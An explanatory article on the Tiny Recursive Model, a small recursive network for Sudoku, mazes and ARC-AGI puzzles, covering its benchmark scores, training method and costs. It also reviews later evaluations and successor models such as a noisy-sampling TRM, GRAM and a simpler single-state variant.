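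Surprisingly, the two-layer version did better than a four-layer version with twice as many parameters and about the same depth. Larger networks usually do better. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspected overfitting, which happens when a network learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the general rule, but wrote that no theory supported this explanation.

Some of the failed experiments are consistent with overfitting. For instance, accuracy also fell sharply when Jolicoeur-Martineau enlarged the network with a mixture of experts. But a larger network could do worse for other reasons, such as being harder to train through repeated calls. A fairly direct test would be to train both network sizes on the full set of 3.8 million puzzles from which Wang and colleagues drew their 1,000. If overfitting is the cause, the smaller network's advantage should shrink or disappear. The paper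 does not report such a test.

### Scores on the four benchmarks

TRM's other three benchmarks use larger grids. In Maze-Hard, the model must draw a shortest route through a maze of 30 by 30 cells. Wang and colleagues kept only mazes whose shortest route is longer than 110, with 1,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The other two are ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version from 2025, and its puzzles more often combine several rules. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle in its test sets.

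All four benchmarks have few training examples, so Jolicoeur-Martineau used augmentation, which means making extra versions of a puzzle without changing its underlying rule. The training data included 1,000 reshuffled versions of each Sudoku, eight rotations and reflections of each maze, and 1,000 versions of each ARC-AGI puzzle with different colours, orientations or positions.

TRM inherited an unusual approach to ARC-AGI from HRM. It receives only one input grid and a puzzle identifier, a learned label for that puzzle and its augmentation, whereas a person looks at the example pairs and the test grid together. The training data include the example pairs of the test puzzles but not the test answers, and the model has to learn which rule goes with each identifier during training. At test time, it solves the 1,000 augmented versions of a puzzle, reverses the augmentations, and submits the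 most common answers. It can't attempt a puzzle whose identifier was not in its training data, so a new puzzle requires more training.

These are the accuracies in the paper, including an ordinary network with the same number of parameters as HRM:

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 27 million | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
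| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with self-attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without self-attention | 5 million (Sudoku), 19 million (others) | 87.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

TRM beat HRM on every benchmark, but no single version was best on all of them. The version without self-attention solved 87.4% of the Sudokus but none of the mazes. It needs many more parameters for a large grid, and Jolicoeur-Martineau thought this excess capacity probably contributed to its failure on the mazes.

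TRM's advantage is clearest on Sudoku. The maze comparison is slightly biased towards TRM, because HRM's score comes from Wang and colleagues, who did not use augmentation for that benchmark. The difference on ARC-AGI-2 is three or four puzzles out of 120.

The ARC-AGI scores also come from public puzzles. When ARC Prize tested HRM on hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. Later studies by other researchers gave TRM similar scrutiny, including *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025).

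According to the paper's abstract, TRM outscored most large language models on ARC-AGI. It beat several well-known models from 2025, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2, and DeepSeek R1, which scored 15.8% and 1.3% with nearly 100,000 times as many parameters as TRM. However, two systems in the paper's results table scored higher than TRM. xAI's Grok-4 scored 66.7% and 16.0%, and a custom system built around it scored 79.6% and 29.4%.

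Language models have since scored far higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% and 95.8% in November 2026. The fairness of the 2025 comparison is also debatable, because the language models were general-purpose, while the Tiny Recursive Model was trained on the test puzzles' own examples.

### Cost and recognition

Training TRM is cheap by the standards of modern AI. The ARC-AGI runs took about three days on four of Nvidia's H100 chips. The Sudoku runs usually took less than 36 hours on one L40S, a less powerful chip, and the maze runs took less than a day on four L40S chips. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a cost of $252 for the ARC-AGI-2 result. These figures do not cover the many experiments behind the design.

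The Digital Research Alliance of Canada and Mila, the academic institute that gives SAIL Montreal its office space, provided some of the project's computing resources. Anyone, including companies, can use the code for free.

Discussing the result in a post on X reported by VentureBeat, Jolicoeur-Martineau called it "a trap" to believe that hard tasks require enormous models from large corporations. TRM's results support this view for puzzles with a fixed format and a single correct answer. The paper is more cautious, noting that TRM can give only one answer to each question and suggesting that it be extended to tasks where several answers are possible.

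In December 2025 the paper won first place and $50,000 in the ARC Prize competition's paper awards, out of 90 entries (ARC Prize, 2025). These awards were for new ideas. A team called NVARC won the separate contest for the highest score on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with 24%.

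## What later tests and successor models showed

Tests published since October 2025 have clarified where TRM's scores come from. On ARC-AGI, the model depends on training with the test puzzles' own examples and gains a lot from voting over many copies of each puzzle. Language models now score more than twice as high as TRM on ARC-AGI-1 and about twelve times as high on ARC-AGI-2. TRM is better at Sudoku than its original score suggested, because it solves many more puzzles given more time or several attempts.

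### What the ARC-AGI score depends on

Roye-Azar and colleagues tested a trained copy of TRM that ARC Prize had released for checking the model's results. They used the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and allowed one answer per puzzle instead of the official two. The model solved 40.00% of the puzzles with the usual vote over 1,000 augmented copies and 29.25% with a single pass over the original puzzle, so the vote accounted for about a quarter of the score.

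They then kept the vote but replaced the correct puzzle identifier with either a blank one or random ones. Accuracy fell to zero in both cases. This follows from the design, since the identifier is TRM's only source of information about the rule at test time.

Jolicoeur-Martineau gave each augmented copy of each puzzle its own identifier, a list of 512 numbers that training adjusts. The ARC-AGI-1 experiment used 800 puzzles and 160 more from a related collection called ConceptARC. At 1,000 copies each, that makes up to 960,000 lists, or about 490 million numbers, none of which are included in the usual count of 7 million parameters. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggested that an identifier works like a key that retrieves a small program for its puzzle, which the network then carries out, but they did not examine the model's internals to test this.

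They also wrote that the evaluation identifiers do not overlap with the training identifiers. That is correct, but both sets of puzzles are used in training, so the statement could give the wrong impression that the evaluation puzzles are left out. Chollet and colleagues describe TRM as a network that learns a task from the task's own examples and does all its important task-specific training at test time.

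This is fair, since the test answers stay hidden and a human solver studies the same examples. But TRM needs more training before it can attempt a new puzzle, whereas a language model can read the examples in its prompt.

### Whether more recursion helps

Roye-Azar and colleagues also measured the model's accuracy at different depths of recursion. It was 38.25% after the first step and 40.50% after the fourth, a difference of nine puzzles, and did not change when they continued to six steps. They concluded that the recursion is effectively shallow, though it may still help the model learn. ARC Prize had similarly found that HRM's repeated steps mattered mostly during training.

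The study covers one trained copy and one benchmark. Its "steps" also seem to be the four updates this copy makes to its latent state within a round, not the 16 improvement steps.

Hard Sudokus give a very different result. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two trained TRMs on 1,000 of the hardest puzzles from the Sudoku-Extreme test set for 512 improvement steps instead of 16. The share of puzzles solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for the version with self-attention, and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the version without it. Over two-thirds of the puzzles unsolved at step 16 were solved by step 512. Among those that the self-attention version solved after step 16, the median solution came at step 62.

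These figures count a puzzle as solved if the model produced the correct grid at any step. This does not inflate them, because the self-attention version kept the solution without interruption on 859 of the 875 puzzles it solved, and it briefly lost the other 16 but recovered them all by step 512. By the collection's own ratings, the puzzles it never solved were no harder than the ones it solved.

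The contrast probably comes from differences between the puzzles. In ARC-AGI, the identifier already supplies the rule, so the model only has to apply it to one grid. Sudoku's rules never change, but a hard puzzle can require a long search.

### The comparison with language models

*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Like TRM, it learned from the evaluation puzzles' examples, with the test answers hidden, and had a learned label for each puzzle. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, almost the same as TRM. If TRM's ARC-AGI score came mainly from recursion, an ordinary network trained in the same way should have done much worse.

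This suggests that the training method matters more than recursion on these puzzles, although the network's design still counts. The ordinary network in Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper reached only 21.0% on ARC-AGI-1.

Roye-Azar and colleagues directly compared TRM with a language model, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. After brief fine-tuning on ARC-AGI-1's training puzzles, Llama solved about 2% of the evaluation puzzles. They called this a naive baseline, and it is weak evidence about language models in general, since they used no augmented copies of the puzzles and did not let the model reason in text. TRM was about 130 times faster per grid, but its full score requires 1,000 passes per puzzle.

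GPT-6.2 solves nearly all of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and systems that run offline have also improved greatly. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams scored above 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the 4 December results. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

ARC Prize has moved on to ARC-AGI-3, in which a program must explore an interactive environment without being told the rules or the goal. TRM, which turns one grid into another, does not fit that format.

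The claim that a tiny model reasons better than large ones is therefore out of date for ARC-AGI. It is still impressive that such a specialised model needed so little data and computation.

### Many noisy attempts

An ordinary TRM always gives the same answer to the same puzzle, so rerunning it does not help when it gets stuck. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) presents a solution that requires no retraining. Jolicoeur-Martineau signed the paper as an independent researcher and her co-authors listed Mila as their affiliation, so it is not a Samsung publication.

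Their program starts up to 100 runs of the same puzzle in parallel and adds small random numbers to the latent state at every improvement step. The runs diverge, and some reach a solution that the ordinary model misses. On one puzzle that TRM had failed to solve, 8 of 100 noisy runs succeeded. The program then submits the answer with the highest halting signal, which is TRM's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct.

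On Sudoku-Extreme, accuracy rose from 87.28% to 98.75% with 100 runs of 64 steps each. At least one run was correct on 99.06% of the puzzles, so selecting by the halting signal nearly always gave a correct answer when any run had produced one.

The method helped much less on mazes. At least one run matched the stored answer on 95.7% of them, but choosing a run by the halting signal gave 84.5%, compared with 83.8% for the ordinary model and 87.0% for a simple majority vote. On ARC-AGI-2, the official two-attempt score stayed at 9.72%. Sghaier and colleagues suspect that the method helps less when a correct answer is harder to recognise.

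Majority voting can lower accuracy on N-Queens, a puzzle about placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Many boards have several valid solutions, so correct runs split their votes among them, while failed runs often produce the same wrong board. On 16-by-16 boards, voting lowered accuracy from 48.1% to 43.1%, while the halting signal raised it to 75.5%.

The paper also revived the comparison with language models, using 49 logic puzzles of five types from the Pencil Puzzle Bench collection. The noisy TRM solved 91.2% of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 34.7%, the best result among the language models that answered from a single prompt. Seven language models together solved 55.1%, counting every puzzle that any of them got right.

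Each attempt cost roughly a tenth of a cent with TRM and $2.91 with Claude. But TRM had trained on tens of thousands of puzzles of these same types, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the language models had trained on anything similar. The language models date from early 2026 or before, and the paper has no results for their successors.

### Randomness learned in training

In *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, Baek, Jo and colleagues (2026) made randomness part of the training itself. Their model, GRAM, comes from KAIST in South Korea, Mila and New York University. Bengio is a co-author, but Samsung had no part in it.

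GRAM keeps a fast and a slow latent state. Each time it updates the slow state, it first calculates an ordinary result $u$ and then adds a random adjustment:

$$h = u + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(u),\, \sigma^2(u)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the new slow state. The network learns the average adjustment $\mu$, which steers the state in a useful direction, and the spread $\sigma$, which controls how widely it explores. During training, a helper that is given the correct answer proposes adjustments, and the model learns to make similar ones without the answer.

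With one attempt per puzzle, GRAM solved 86.6% of Sudoku-Extreme, compared with 83.6% for TRM when Baek and colleagues retrained it. Both figures are averages of three training runs, which varied by about two points, so the difference is not very reliable. With 20 attempts per puzzle and a majority vote, GRAM reached 96.1%.

TRM reached 92.1% using about the same amount of computation over 320 consecutive steps, but it took 15 times as long because its steps can't run in parallel. The project page for *Generative Recursive Reasoning* still shows older figures, 97.0% for GRAM and 90.5% for TRM, which make the gap look larger.

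GRAM's learned direction makes little difference on Sudoku. A version that kept the random spread but removed the learned direction scored 96.0%. On N-Queens, where a puzzle can have several solutions, the same change cut accuracy from 100% to 62.1%.

GRAM's advantage over TRM also looks largest on N-Queens. On 10-by-10 boards, GRAM solved 89.7% in one run, while TRM solved 17.5%. But Sghaier and colleagues got 82.4% on boards of that size from an ordinary TRM trained only on boards with exactly one solution. Baek and colleagues' training data included boards with several solutions, which gives the model conflicting targets. The test sets also differ, and nearly all the solutions in Sghaier and colleagues' 10-by-10 test had appeared in training. Still, some of TRM's weakness on such puzzles probably comes from its training examples rather than its lack of randomness.

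### One state instead of two

Jolicoeur-Martineau concluded from her tests that TRM needs separate states for its answer and its working memory. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) showed that one state is enough if parts of it change slowly.

The state in their model is a list of 512 numbers for each cell of the puzzle. After each call of the network, the program updates each number $s_d$ by mixing in the network's new output $f_d$:

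$$s_d \leftarrow (1-a_d)\,s_d + a_d\,f_d$$

The rate $a_d$ is fixed in advance and ranges from 1 at one end of the list, where the new output completely replaces the old value, to 1/49 at the other, where the value changes gradually. The program reads the answer only from the slower half. The fast numbers can serve as working memory, but they affect the answer only through the slow ones.

The researchers removed these features one at a time on Sudoku-Extreme. The full model scored 91.2% at the end of training. Reading the answer from the whole list lowered the score to 86.9%, and giving every number the same rate lowered it to 81.9%. Without averaging, the model learned its training puzzles almost perfectly but scored only 55.0% on new ones.

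These results support Jolicoeur-Martineau's reasoning that the model benefits from keeping its answer apart from its working memory. They revise her conclusion, however, because the model doesn't need two separate states to do this.

The new, simpler model also trains more reliably. In the same study, TRM peaked at 88.3% but fell to 77.3% by the end of training, while the simpler model fell by only about one point. The simpler model scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with TRM's published 44.6%, and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 7.8%. The difference on ARC-AGI-2 is less than one puzzle.

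Glass and colleagues also found an error in TRM's maze training. The code rotates or reflects a maze together with its stored shortest path, but many mazes have several equally short paths, and the altered path is often not the one the test counts as correct. After they fixed this, TRM averaged 94.5% at its best, compared with the published 85.3%.

### Single attempts and many attempts

The highest Sudoku scores come from many attempts, so they are not a fair measure of how good each model is on its own. The table separates them:

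| Model on Sudoku-Extreme | One run, 16 steps | One run, more steps | Many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM, tested by Sghaier and colleagues | 87.3% | – | 98.75% (100 runs, 64 steps) |
| TRM, retrained by Baek and colleagues | 83.6% | 92.1% (320 steps) | – |
| GRAM | 86.6% | – | 96.1% (20 runs) |
| TRM, retrained by Glass and colleagues, at its best | 88.3% | – | – |
| Simpler TRM, end of training | 91.2% | 96.7% (64 steps) | – |

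The simpler model has the best score for a single run, and with 64 steps it slightly exceeds GRAM's result from 20 runs. Nobody has yet published a test that combines the simpler model with noisy parallel attempts, though Glass and colleagues suggest one.

These models' ARC-AGI scores don't divide as neatly. GRAM scored 50.3% and 9.5% without parallel sampling, but, like TRM and the simpler model, it still used a vote over 1,000 augmented copies and was allowed two answers.

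### Reasoning without readable steps

*Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search*, by Efstathiou and Balwani, made it clearer why noise helps. The paper, presented at a workshop of ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, analysed the latent states of a TRM as it solved Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into recurring patterns.

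TRM formed a first guess early, and the patterns then mostly repeated in cycles that stabilised the guess instead of improving it. A run's outcome depended on its starting state, and in failed runs the error stayed high. Adding noise to the starting answer and making several attempts freed many of these runs. The researchers concluded that the model searches among possible stable states instead of working steadily towards the solution.

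The long runs by Krishna and colleagues complicate this account. Many runs that looked stuck at step 16 eventually succeeded, and in those that never succeeded, the latent states kept changing. A state can change a lot while its error stays about the same, so the two studies may be describing the same behaviour over different lengths of time.

Krishna and colleagues also found that the latent state changes sharply at the step that produces the solution and then almost stops moving, though even then it is stable only in some directions. In the self-attention version, a small disturbance along the state's own path typically shrinks to about 0.3 of its size in one step, while one in the most sensitive direction grows about 27-fold before later steps dampen it.

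Researchers need such indirect measurements because TRM does not reason in words. A language model can write out its reasoning for people to read, although the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. TRM instead produces a series of draft grids. An observer can see that a 7 became a 4 between two steps, but the reason for the change is in the latent state, which people cannot read.

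The lack of an explanation matters little for Sudoku, where anyone can check a finished grid against the rules, but it would matter more if similar models were used for work whose results are hard to check. The halting signal could not replace an explanation, because it is only a single estimate of confidence and was already unreliable on mazes.
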